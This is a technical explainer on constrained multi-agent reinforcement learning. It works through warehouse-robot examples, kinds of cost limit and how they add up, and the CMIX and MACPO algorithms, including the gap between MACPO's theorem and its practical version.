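# Constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning: keeping each agent within its safety limits when each sees only part of the environment

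## Background: learning agents, costs and limited views

Constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how several machines or programs can learn a task together by trial and error while each keeps some measured harm under a limit. For example, suppose twenty warehouse robots carry goods along shared aisles. Each robot's cameras and range sensors cover only the few metres around it, and the operator allows each robot an average of one collision per thousand trips. A robot that rounds a corner may hit another that it could not see, and the collision counts against both. The central difficulty is keeping every robot within its limit when none of them sees what the others see.

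Some limits avoid this difficulty. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) gives the example of a wireless network whose transmitters maximise throughput together while each keeps to its own transmission budget. Each transmitter can check its budget by counting what it has sent. Avoiding collisions is harder to check because it depends on where other machines are. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) give the example of drones that must keep a minimum distance from one another, a condition that no single drone can check for the whole fleet. They list learning to respect such limits from local views among the field's open problems.

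### One agent and one limit

In reinforcement learning the learner, or agent, acts in steps. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, which in the warehouse would comprise the position, speed and load of every robot. The agent takes an action $a$. The environment returns a reward $r$, a number that measures progress on the task, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and learning means adjusting the policy to raise the expected total reward:

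$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The usual way to add a safety limit is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. The environment now returns a second number at each step, the cost $c$, which might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Replacing $r$ with $c$ in the formula above gives the expected total cost, $J_c(\pi)$. The agent then has to solve

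$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit. A policy that satisfies every limit is feasible. The limit here applies to an average over many runs, so a single run may exceed it; stricter and looser kinds of limit exist.

A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for each unit of cost and then use ordinary reinforcement learning, but nobody knows the right penalty in advance. Suppose a robot can take a fast route, worth 10 points of reward with one expected scrape, or a slow route, worth 6 points with none, and the limit is an average of 0.25 scrapes per trip. The best feasible policy takes the fast route on a quarter of trips and earns 7 points on average. If the penalty is below 4 points per scrape, the robot does best by always taking the fast route, which incurs four times the permitted cost. If the penalty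 is above 4, it does best by always taking the slow route, which earns one point less per trip than the best feasible policy. At exactly 4 the two routes tie, so every mixture of them has the same penalised reward, including mixtures that exceed the limit.

The number 4 is the difference in reward between the two routes, which the robot was supposed to learn. In a task with thousands of states, the designer could not guess it. Kushwaha and colleagues note that a weighted sum of reward and cost needs tuning and does not guarantee that the limit holds. The example also illustrates Altman's result that, when a problem has limits, the best policy may have to choose at random but needs only the current state, not the past. Both parts of that result are harder to apply when there are several agents with partial views.

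### Multipliers, critics and advantages

Most methods in this field keep the penalty but adjust it as they go. The adjustable penalty is a multiplier, which one can read as the price of exceeding the limit. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and moves the price by a small step $\beta$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\beta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$$

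The Lagrange multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit, falls while the policy is below it, and never drops below zero. A primal-dual method alternates between improving the policy under the current multiplier and updating the multiplier.

In the two-route example, a round on the fast route exceeds the limit by 0.75 and raises the multiplier, while a round on the slow route falls 0.25 below the limit and lowers the multiplier. The multiplier eventually hovers around 4, with about three slow rounds for every fast one. The cost averaged over the rounds equals the limit, but no single policy has that cost, and the policy in use when the method stops may exceed the limit. With one agent, picking one of the past policies at random for each trip easily fixes this. When several agents choose independently, this fix may not be available, and multipliers can then fail outright.

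To improve a policy, the algorithm also has to work out which actions deserve the credit for a good or bad total. A critic is a learned estimate of the total still to come from a given state. For reward, it estimates

$$V_{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in the same state. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

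$$A_{\pi}(s,a)=Q_{\pi}(s,a)-V_{\pi}(s),$$

where $Q_{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. Cost has its own critic and its own advantage, $A^{c}_{\pi}$, with the same formulas and $c$ in place of $r$. The learning step makes an action more likely when $A_{\pi}-\lambda A^{c}_{\pi}$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. An action that gains 3 points of reward and adds half a unit of cost is worth taking at a price of 4, where the sum is $+1$, but not at a price of 8, where it is $-1$. The multiplier thus reaches every decision the agent learns, and an error in the cost critic does too.

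### Several agents: who sees what

Two standard models extend this picture to several agents, and they differ in what they assume about sight.

The constrained Markov game keeps the single shared state and gives each agent its own actions, costs and limits. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, supplied the version that much later work adopted. All agents receive the same reward. Agent $i$ pays a cost that depends on the state and on its own action, and the expected total of that cost must stay under the agent's own limit. Each agent draws its action separately, so the probability of a joint action is a product:

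$$\pi(\mathbf{a}|s)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi^{i}(a^{i}|s)$$

Policies of this form are independent policies. Each agent's costs still depend on the other agents' actions, because every action changes the next state for everyone. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light. The other drivers are in no immediate danger of hitting a pedestrian, but the traffic that follows may soon put them in that danger. Other papers, such as *SafeDiSTL* (2026), use a single cost and limit for the whole team.

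The $s$ in the formula means that every agent's choice may depend on the full state, so a robot knows what is around the corner. Under that assumption, having many agents hardly changes what is achievable. One could compute the best deterministic joint policy centrally and give each agent its own part, and their actions would be coordinated because all of them see the same state.

The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) does not assume that agents can see the state. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it as a team problem with one shared reward and a hidden state. After each joint action, agent $i$ receives only its own observation $o_i$, with a probability that depends on the new state and the joint action. Its policy is $\pi_i(a_i|h_i)$, where the history $h_i$ is the list of its own past observations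 and actions. Memory is useful here because past observations can still matter. For example, a robot that saw another enter the next aisle ten seconds ago should still take account of it. Many papers use policies that react only to the latest observation, but Amato warns that these can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

Hiding the state makes the problem much harder. In the worst case, the computation needed to find the best policy grows polynomially with problem size when the state is fully observed, but essentially doubly exponentially in a Dec-POMDP. Amato also counts the deterministic joint policies for a small problem with four agents, each with four actions and five possible observations, over ten steps. The count has about 24 million digits if each agent acts only on its own observations, and roughly $2\times10^{28}$ digits if every agent can see all the others'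 observations. Almost none of the policies in the larger set can therefore be split into parts that each agent could carry out from its own view.

A plain Dec-POMDP has no costs. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) adds them for five agents that defend a simulated computer network. Each agent receives 210 yes-or-no readings from its own part of the network and picks one of up to 242 responses. The disruption that the team causes over an episode has to stay within set budgets, but no agent sees the running total.

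Some papers mix the two models. Gu and colleagues define policies on the full state and prove on that basis that their idealised algorithm improves the reward and respects every limit at each iteration. In the pseudocode of their practical algorithms, however, each agent acts on its own observation $o^{i}_t$, and only the critics receive the state. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeat the full-state definition in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a widely used set of test environments. The difference between state and observations matters because, as Amato notes, the guarantees for the one-agent-at-a-time updates on which the proof relies hold only when every agent sees everything. The theorem therefore does not cover agents that act on observations, and their good results are evidence about those agents in those tests. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning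 under coupled policies* points out that existing decentralised algorithms also assume access to the global state.

*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) goes further and argues that the constrained formulation requires policies that depend on the joint state, which makes local execution infeasible when views are partial. That seems too strong, because a constrained Markov game can have a cost that depends on the state while each policy depends on the agent's own observation, as in *SafeDiSTL*. Partial views do shrink the set of available policies, so a limit that agents with full sight could meet may be out of reach for any set of local policies. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) defines the limits on local observations too, so that each agent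 can check its own, but an agent's limit then leaves out hazards outside its view.

### Three kinds of sharing

Agents that "cannot share what they observe" may still share a good deal, and results depend on what exactly they share and when.

**Information during training.** Most methods train the agents in a simulator, where the algorithm can read the full state and everyone's actions, and then have each agent act on its own observations. This is called centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE). The idea predates reinforcement learning, going back to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s. Amato (2024) remarks in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that nobody has formally defined it, and counts as central training any use of information that the agents will lack during execution. Typically, a central critic uses all the agents' information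 to estimate the value of their separate local policies. A critic that receives only the state, and not the agents' histories, gives biased estimates when agents see only part of the environment.

Once training ends, the critics are no longer used and the multipliers are no longer updated. Nothing then measures an agent's cost or corrects its behaviour unless the designers add a separate safeguard. Whether the agents stay within the limit depends on their trained policies and on how closely the real warehouse resembles the simulated one.

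Agents may also communicate while they act. If they could exchange unlimited messages without delay or noise, the best plan would be for every agent to send all its observations at every step, and the team would then face the same problem as a single agent with all their sensors. Real channels are more limited, so methods differ in what agents send and when. In *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026), agents write to a shared blackboard when a hazard is detected, posting short signals about their state, their intentions and whether they will give way. Each agent still picks its own action. But agents that stay within a limit with the blackboard may exceed it without one, so such results are little evidence of how safe agents would be with only their own sensors.

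Agents can share a random draw, such as a seed that all of them store before they start. The draw carries no information about the environment, and the agents don't have to communicate during the run. But it lets them correlate their choices, which independent policies cannot do. MAVEN (2019) draws a single random value at the start of each episode and makes every agent's choices depend on it throughout, to help the team explore.

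Suppose that in each run two robots reach opposite ends of a narrow aisle at the same moment, and neither can see the other. If both enter, they collide. A robot that waits delivers late, and to stay within its limit, each robot may be late in at most half of its runs. If their policies are independent, each must enter at least half the time, so they collide in at least a quarter of runs. If they instead use a shared fair coin flip to decide which one enters, each is late exactly half the time and they never collide.

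Without the lateness limits, the coin would not help, because one robot could always go first. More generally, shared randomness can help a team that must meet cost limits, but not one that only maximises reward, because every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic.

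## What a cost limit can mean, and how limits add up

The warehouse robots' limits, one collision per thousand trips and late arrival in at most half of the runs, are both averages over many runs. An operator might instead want no collisions at all, or a collision in at most one run in a hundred. A policy can meet one of these limits while breaking another. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven kinds in common use for a single agent and note how little work relates them. With several agents, the designer also has to decide whose cost to limit.

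### Totals, peaks and probabilities

Let $c_t$ be the cost at step $t$ of an episode, which is one run from step 0 to step $T$. The constrained Markov decision process limits the expected discounted total:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}c_t\Big]\le d$$

This form is popular largely because it matches the formula for reward, which makes multipliers easy to use. But few operators count harm this way, since discounting shrinks late costs. At $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that incurs no cost for the first half of a thousand-step episode, and then a cost of 1 at every step, has a discounted total of only about 0.65.

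Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the undiscounted total, which for that robot is 500:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}c_t\Big]\le d$$

This is closer to how an operator would count, but it is still an average over episodes. A mean cost of 1 may come from a scrape with a cost of 1 in every episode, or from a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred and zero in the rest.

For some costs, the total within each episode matters. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. A car that uses 90% of its battery on an average trip may still run out on some trips. The designer can instead limit the probability that the total exceeds $d$, or require that it never does. Wachi and colleagues show that the stricter requirement is equivalent to requiring, at every step, that the next cost not exceed what remains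 of $d$. The agent therefore has to track what remains, as a battery gauge does for the car. If a team shares one limit, each agent's count has to include what the others have used.

A peak limit applies to the largest cost at any one step:

$$\max_{0\le t\le T} c_t\le m$$

It describes a single episode, so the designer must also say how many episodes may exceed it. Allowing a fraction $\delta$ of them gives a limit on the probability of any violation:

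$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\max_{0\le t\le T} c_t> m\Big)\le\delta$$

With $\delta=0$, the agent may not exceed $m$ at any step of any episode. In *HMARL-CBF*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) want this strictest kind of limit for vehicles that share a road. They object that a limit on a discounted total enforces safety only "in a statistical sense". Methods that forbid every violation usually check or correct each action before the agent takes it.

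The table below compares three policies. The first scrapes a shelf at the first step of every episode, at a cost of 1. The second crashes at the first step of one episode in a hundred, at a cost of 100. The third scrapes a shelf at step 100 of every episode.

| Measure | Scrape at the start | Rare crash | Scrape at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted total ($\gamma=0.99$) | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
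| Expected undiscounted total | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest cost at any step, worst episode | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Probability of any cost | 100% | 1% | 100% |

A limit on the undiscounted total cost either allows all three policies or rules out all three. If at most 5% of episodes may contain any cost, only the policy with the rare crash is feasible, but that policy is also the only one that violates a limit of 10 on the cost of any single step.

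Some limits do imply others. Suppose every unsafe step costs 1. Boole's inequality, which bounds the chance that at least one of several events happens by the sum of their chances, then gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{any unsafe step})\le\mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

An agent that averages at most 0.01 unsafe steps per episode has a violation in at most 1% of episodes. Wachi and colleagues note that probability limits are hard to optimise directly, and that one earlier method limits the expected number of unsafe steps instead. This can be much stricter than the probability limit. A policy that has 100 unsafe steps in one episode out of a hundred, and none in the others, meets a 1% probability limit, but its expected count is 1, a hundred times the 0.01 limit.

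The implication holds for undiscounted counts, and discounting weakens it. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked out by how much. Suppose the designer wants at most a fraction $\delta$ of episodes to contain a violation. The designer spreads that allowance evenly over the $T+1$ steps and limits the discounted count to

$$\frac{\delta}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}.$$

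The guarantee that follows is not $\delta$ but

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{any unsafe step})\le\delta\,\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, a target of 1% guarantees only 1.7% for an episode of 100 steps and 30% for one of 500. For 1,000 steps, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. A policy reaches the bound if all its violations come at the last step, where the discount is heaviest. Dividing the limit by $\kappa$ restores the original target but makes the limit on early steps much stricter.

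Limiting the share of time an agent spends in danger is also weaker than limiting the chance of any violation. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, point out that being safe often enough on average over the steps is necessary but not sufficient for a safe episode. A robot that is safe at each step with probability 99%, independently of the other steps, completes only 37% of its hundred-step episodes without a violation.

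### Whose cost the limit covers

In the constrained Markov game of Gu and colleagues, each agent has its own limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c^{i}_t\Big]\le d^{i}\quad\text{for every agent } i$$

*Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Inverter-based Volt-VAR Control* (2020), on voltage control in power grids, had already used separate limits of this kind over a fixed number of steps.

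Some hazards arise only from two agents together. Gu and colleagues mention two cars that enter an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other, though either could have crossed safely alone. Ahmad and colleagues express such hazards directly, with a function $b^i_j(s^i,s^j)$ that must never fall below zero, such as the distance between vehicles $i$ and $j$ minus the smallest distance allowed. The number of conditions grows quickly with the number of agents (twenty robots form 190 pairs), but each agent only has to consider those it can observe.

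The third option is to limit the team's cost, often as an average over the $n$ agents:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c^{i}_t\Big]\le d$$

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) use this form in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, but they keep an average safety score above a threshold instead of a cost below one.

Agents can meet a limit on their average cost even when one of them exceeds it. If three robots have expected costs of 5, 5 and 50, their average is 20, which meets a limit of 25 although one robot's cost is twice that limit. If costs cannot be negative, an average limit of $d$ across $n$ agents allows a single agent a cost of up to $nd$, which is 500 for twenty robots and a limit of 25.

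Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost. *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2024) also limits an average, using the example of a planner who divides a repair budget among damaged structures after a disaster. An average suits that case because a dollar spent on any structure uses up the same amount of the budget. It doesn't suit collisions, because the good record of the other two robots doesn't protect people who work near the third.

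The literature does not always separate the two cases. Chen and colleagues cite Gu and colleagues as using the same "standard setting", although Chen and colleagues limit an average and Gu and colleagues limit each agent. The comparison is defensible because the formulation of Chen and colleagues allows any number of limits, so a designer can add one for each agent and set every other agent's score in it to zero. But the designer has to add these limits explicitly, because a policy that meets a single average limit may still leave an agent far above its own limit.

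### Adding up costs and failures

A team's expected cost is the sum of its members' expected costs, no matter how much their mishaps depend on one another. The sum is only meaningful if it counts each mishap once.

Suppose the operator allows the fleet ten collisions a month and counts each collision against both robots. In a month with eight collisions, the robots' individual counts add up to sixteen, so the fleet appears to be over its limit when it is not. Double counting also makes the limit too strict if the operator divides it among the robots. With twenty robots, each gets a limit of 0.5, and because every collision counts against two of them, the fleet can have only five collisions. Dividing the total by two does not fix the count, because a robot hitting a shelf adds one to the sum and a three-robot pile-up adds three.

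Counting half a collision for each robot gives the correct total, but then a robot with a limit of one collision may take part in two. It may be simplest to keep two records, one of the robots involved and one of the collisions. How much of a shared cost to assign to each agent in training is a separate problem.

Unlike totals, individual peaks add up to the combined peak only if they occur at the same time. If twenty chargers each peak at 5 kilowatts, their combined peak could be anywhere from 5 to 100 kilowatts, depending on when they run. Limiting each charger to 5 kilowatts therefore guarantees only that the combined peak won't exceed 100 kilowatts.

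Probabilities also depend on how failures coincide. If each of twenty robots fails in 1% of episodes, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%.$$

If all the failures have one cause, such as a lost wireless signal, the chance is 1%. If no two robots ever fail in the same episode, it is 20%, which is the upper bound from Boole's inequality. Each collision between robots involves at least two of them, so at most 10% of episodes can contain one.

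Agents that share an environment rarely fail independently, so Boole's bound is the safe choice. To hold the fleet to a 1% chance of failure, the designer would allow each robot 0.05%. Over a 500-step episode, that is one chance in a million per robot per step.

A designer who has a limit for the whole team can always divide it into separate limits. If every agent stays within its share, the team stays within the total:

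$$C^{i}\le d^{i}\ \text{for every } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sum_i C^{i}\le\sum_i d^{i}$$

Let $C^i$ be the expected cost of agent $i$. If every agent stays within its own limit, the team's total cost stays within the sum of those limits. The converse is false, and replacing a shared limit with separate ones can reduce the team's reward. Suppose two robots share a limit of 10. Robot A works in busy aisles and gains 4 points of reward per unit of cost, while robot B gains 1. If each has a limit of 5, they earn 25 points together. If A may use the full 10, they earn 40. Under separate limits, the Lagrange multipliers are 4 for A and 1 for B, so moving one unit of the limit from B to A adds 3 points.

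That trade is efficient if the limit is on money or energy, but if the limit is on collisions, it concentrates the danger in A's aisles. One compromise is to keep the team limit and add a looser cap on each robot. With a cap of 8, A uses 8 units and B uses 2, and they earn 34 points.

### CMIX: peak and average limits together

*CMIX* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2021) combines limits in roughly this way for agents that act on their own observations. It covers both peak limits, which apply at every step, and average limits, which apply to expected discounted totals. Liu, Geng and colleagues believed it was the first method with central training and local execution to handle both.

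CMIX builds on QMIX, an earlier method without cost limits. In QMIX, each agent has a neural network that estimates the value of its actions from what it observes. During training, a second network mixes these estimates into a value for the team. The mixing network is built so that a higher estimate for one agent never lowers the team's value, so each agent can choose its own best action without consulting the others.

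Liu and colleagues turn the reward into a limit too, by requiring it to reach a target that the algorithm adjusts as it learns. Every requirement then has a margin, the amount by which the team meets it, and the agents try to make the smallest margin as large as possible. Whenever the team breaks a peak limit, the algorithm subtracts a large constant from every margin as a penalty. This follows earlier single-agent work, including Gattami's *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019).

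The penalty almost rules out violations. If the constant is 100 and the team breaks a peak limit once in a thousand episodes, the expected loss is about 0.1, which a little more slack elsewhere can offset.

When each agent works on its own smallest margin, it can also make trade-offs that the team does not need. Suppose robot A has margins of $+5$ on reward and $-2$ on cost, robot B has $-1$ on reward and $+4$ on cost, and the team's margins are the sums. The team is then at $+4$ and $+2$ and meets both requirements, but A still gives up reward to cut its cost, and B accepts more cost to gain reward. Liu and colleagues add a term to the training objective that shrinks the difference between the team's true smallest margin and the figure that the agents' separate choices maximise.

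One version used a separate mixing network for each requirement, and the other used a single shared network. The test was a grid game in which agents had to get past moving blockers to reach the bottom row. Entering a trap broke the peak limit, and the average cost per agent per step could be at most 0.3. Both versions had almost no trap entries, as did a set of independent learners that took the same limits into account. Only the version with separate networks met the average limit, and the other two exceeded it slightly.

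The second test had 30 to 60 vehicles, each choosing whether to receive data directly from a base station or through a neighbouring vehicle. Each vehicle had a maximum delay, and the average delay over the network could be at most 60. All three constrained methods met the limit on each vehicle, but only the two versions of CMIX met the average. This makes sense because a vehicle can judge from the delays of its own links whether it is within its maximum, but the network's average also depends on what the other vehicles choose.

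These results come from one game and one simulated network, and the method does not guarantee that a trained team will stay within its limits. *DePAint* (2023) later handled the same two kinds of limit without a central trainer, and gave each agent its own limits.

### When the score uses a different limit

Researchers often train a method for one kind of limit and score it on another, sometimes with good reason. Mestres and colleagues wanted to limit the probability of any violation, but training on that limit directly tended to stall, possibly because the signal was too sparse. They trained single robots on a discounted total instead and reported the share of episodes with at least one violation. That share estimates the probability they wanted to limit, even though the formal guarantee is loose.

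CMIX discounts costs in its definition but reports a plain average per agent and step. The mismatch is small because the best strategy in the grid game takes only five steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights over those steps would fall from 1 to 0.96.

Discounted and undiscounted totals can differ more in longer episodes. *Safety-Gymnasium* defines a limit on each agent's discounted total, but its tables give the undiscounted cost of an episode divided by the limit, so a score above 1 is a violation. For tasks with several agents, the tables give one figure per task. On a task in which agents jointly control a humanoid body, the constrained algorithm MACPO scores 1.30. If the limit were 25, which the paper uses in a single-agent comparison, the cost would be 32.5. If that cost built up evenly over a thousand steps, the discounted total at $\gamma=0.99$ would be about 3.3, far below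 a limit of 25 on the discounted total.

The policy would therefore exceed the limit under the published score but meet it under the published definition. The reverse cannot happen if the numerical limit is the same, because discounting only makes costs smaller. The episode total is therefore the stricter test. Reporting a single figure probably loses little information here, since the agents move parts of one body and the cost comes from that body's speed, but it could lose a great deal if the agents were twenty separate robots.

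The number of test episodes also matters. Ji and colleagues compared software libraries using ten evaluation rounds on each of three random seeds, or thirty episodes if each round is one episode. A policy that causes damage of 100 in one episode out of a hundred has a 74% chance of incurring no cost in thirty episodes, in which case its measured mean would be 0 instead of 1. If a fleet of twenty robots shares a 1% failure limit equally, each robot may fail in at most 0.05% of episodes. Confirming with 95% confidence that a robot meets that limit takes about 6,000 consecutive episodes without a failure.

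## Keeping every agent within its limit during training

A multiplier rises only after a policy has exceeded its limit. The excess does no harm in a simulator, but it would cause real collisions among robots learning in a working warehouse. Gu and colleagues proposed two methods intended to keep every policy within its limits during training. Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) predicts how each update will change an agent's cost before making it, while MAPPO-Lagrangian uses multipliers. The theorem supporting MACPO applies to an idealised algorithm that cannot be run on a large task.

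### Updating one agent at a time

Agents that all update at once can undo one another's improvements. Suppose two robots stand at opposite ends of a narrow aisle. The team gains 4 points if exactly one of them enters, gains nothing if neither does, and loses 6 if both do. Each robot enters 10% of the time. For robot A, entering is worth $0.9\times4-0.1\times6=3$ points on average, and waiting is worth 0.4. The same is true for robot B, so if both switch to entering at the same time, the team loses 6 points.

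In MACPO, the agents update one at a time, in a new random order each round, and each takes into account the updates already made. If A updates first and learns to enter, B now loses 6 points by entering and gains 4 by waiting, so B learns to wait.

Gu and colleagues took this scheme from HATRPO, a slightly earlier method for teams without cost limits. It rests on an identity, the advantage decomposition. With the agents numbered in the order of their turns,

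$$A_{\pi}(s,\mathbf{a})=\sum_{h=1}^{n}A^{h}_{\pi}(s,\mathbf{a}^{1:h-1},a^{h}).$$

The term for agent $h$ is the gain from its action $a^h$, given the actions of the agents before it, while the agents after it still follow their old policies. Each term is the difference between two successive values, so the intermediate values cancel when the terms are added.

In the aisle, the old policies earn 0.66 points on average. A's advantage from entering is $3-0.66=2.34$. Given that A enters, B's advantage from waiting is $4-3=1$. These add up to 3.34, which is the joint result of 4 points minus the average. If B enters as well, its advantage is $-6-3=-9$ and the total is $-6.66$.

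Each agent in turn makes its own term as large as it can. An agent that finds no improvement can keep its policy, which makes its term zero, so the sum cannot be negative. Some error remains because the advantages describe the states that the old policies visit, and the new policies may visit different ones. Each agent therefore subtracts a penalty that grows with how much its policy changes. With that penalty, the team's reward never falls from one round to the next.

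### The cost bound and the step sizes

Each agent also has to know what a round of updates could do to its cost. Let $\pi$ be the old joint policy and $\bar\pi$ the new one. For an agent $i$ with one cost, Gu and colleagues prove that

$$J^{i}_{c}(\bar\pi)\;\le\;J^{i}_{c}(\pi)+L^{i}_{c}(\bar\pi^{i})+\nu^{i}\sum_{h=1}^{n}D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{h},\bar\pi^{h}),\qquad \nu^{i}=\frac{4\gamma\,\max_{s,a^i}|A^{i}_{c}(s,a^{i})|}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}.$$

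The first term on the right is the agent's current cost. The second, $L^i_c$, is the predicted change in that cost, calculated by adding up the cost advantages of the actions that agent $i$ would now choose in the states that the old policies visit. It does not depend on any other agent's new policy.

The last term is an allowance for everything the prediction misses, including the effect of the other agents' changes. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

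$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The superscript "max" means the largest divergence over all states. Because the joint policy is a product of independent policies, its divergence is at most the sum of the agents' divergences. Each agent's policy update therefore adds to every agent's allowance.

The coefficient $\nu^i$ is large because its denominator contains $(1-\gamma)^2$. With every step, the old and new policies are more likely to have led to different states, and once they have, the cost can differ at every later step.

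An agent can check its own total before it moves, but its move also uses up the allowance of the others. The algorithm protects them by limiting the size of the step. Before agent $h$ updates, it computes how much slack every other agent $k$ has left,

$$d^{k}-J^{k}_{c}(\pi)-L^{k}_{c}(\bar\pi^{k})-\nu^{k}\sum_{u<h}D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{u},\bar\pi^{u}),$$

where $L^k_c$ is zero for agents that have not had their turn. Agent $h$ may then move no further than the smallest of these slacks, each divided by its $\nu^k$.

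Suppose three robots each have a limit of 25 and current costs of 20, 22 and 24, and that their coefficients are equal. The first robot's move may use at most 1 unit of slack, because that is all the third robot has. If it uses 0.6 and also raises its own predicted cost by 4, its remaining slack is $25-20-4-0.6=0.4$. The third robot also has 0.4 left, so the second robot may use at most 0.4. Without this rule, the second robot could respect its own limit and still push the first one over its limit.

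Gu and colleagues conclude that every policy in the sequence keeps all agents within their limits and that reward never falls from one policy to the next. Both properties require the starting policy to be within the limits too, a condition Kushwaha and colleagues include when they restate the result. If an agent later in the order starts above its limit, the formula gives the first agent a negative step size, and no update qualifies. But the pseudocode allows unsafe starting policies, and the experiments start with them.

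The theorem does not guarantee that the team will reach the best feasible policy. An agent exactly at its limit has zero slack, which prevents every other agent from changing its policy. If two agents are at their limits, no agent on the team can change its policy, even if a much better feasible policy exists. This could happen often, because agents that trade cost for reward tend to end up at their limits.

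### From the theorem to a working algorithm

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, the coefficient is

$$\nu=\frac{4\times0.99\times1}{0.01^{2}}=39{,}600.$$

If an agent has a slack of 5 and no predicted change in its own cost, the whole team's total divergence can be at most $5/39{,}600\approx0.00013$. A robot that currently enters an aisle 50% of the time could raise that to about 50.8% in one round if it used the whole allowance. Going from 50% to 99% would take about 86 rounds if the slack stayed at 5 throughout. If twenty robots split the allowance equally, each would need about 390 rounds.

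The same difficulty arises in single-agent methods. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that solving the theoretical problem directly may give very small steps, and they too replace the error terms with a cap on the KL divergence. The practical version of MACPO makes several such substitutions.

| | Idealised algorithm | Practical MACPO |
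|---|---|---|
| Policy | A free choice for every state | A neural network that acts on observations |
| Distance moved | Largest divergence over all states | Average divergence over sampled states |
| Cap on the distance | Recomputed from the other agents' slack | Fixed in advance |
| Agent's own cost | Prediction plus an allowance for error | Linear prediction |
| Other agents' costs | Protected by the step size | No check |

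A practical update starts from recorded runs. The algorithm estimates $g$, the direction in which changing the network's parameters raises reward fastest, and $b$, the corresponding direction for the agent's cost. If $e$ is the amount by which the agent currently exceeds its limit (negative if it has room), the parameter change $x$ solves

$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad e+b^{\top}x\le0,\qquad \tfrac12x^{\top}Hx\le\delta.$$

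The matrix $H$ describes how quickly the average divergence grows as the parameters change, and $\delta$ is the cap on that divergence. The algorithm then runs a backtracking line search, trying the full step first and shortening it until the estimated reward improves and the estimated cost is within the limit.

Sometimes no step qualifies. If an agent is 10 over its limit and the largest permitted step lowers its predicted cost by 2, the two conditions contradict each other. MACPO then makes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the predicted cost as fast as the cap allows:

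$$x=-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

Here the line search sets $\alpha$. The agent in this example would need at least five such rounds, during which it would still exceed its limit. The formula applies to an agent with one cost, and Gu and colleagues give no equivalent for an agent with several.

The fixed cap is far above what the theorem permits. In the experiments with simulated walking robots, it was 0.0065 per agent, about fifty times the entire team's allowance in the calculation above. Multiplying this cap by 39,600 gives an error allowance of 257 for a single agent's move. A cost of 0 or 1 per step has a discounted total of at most 100, so at this cap the bound doesn't exclude any possible total.

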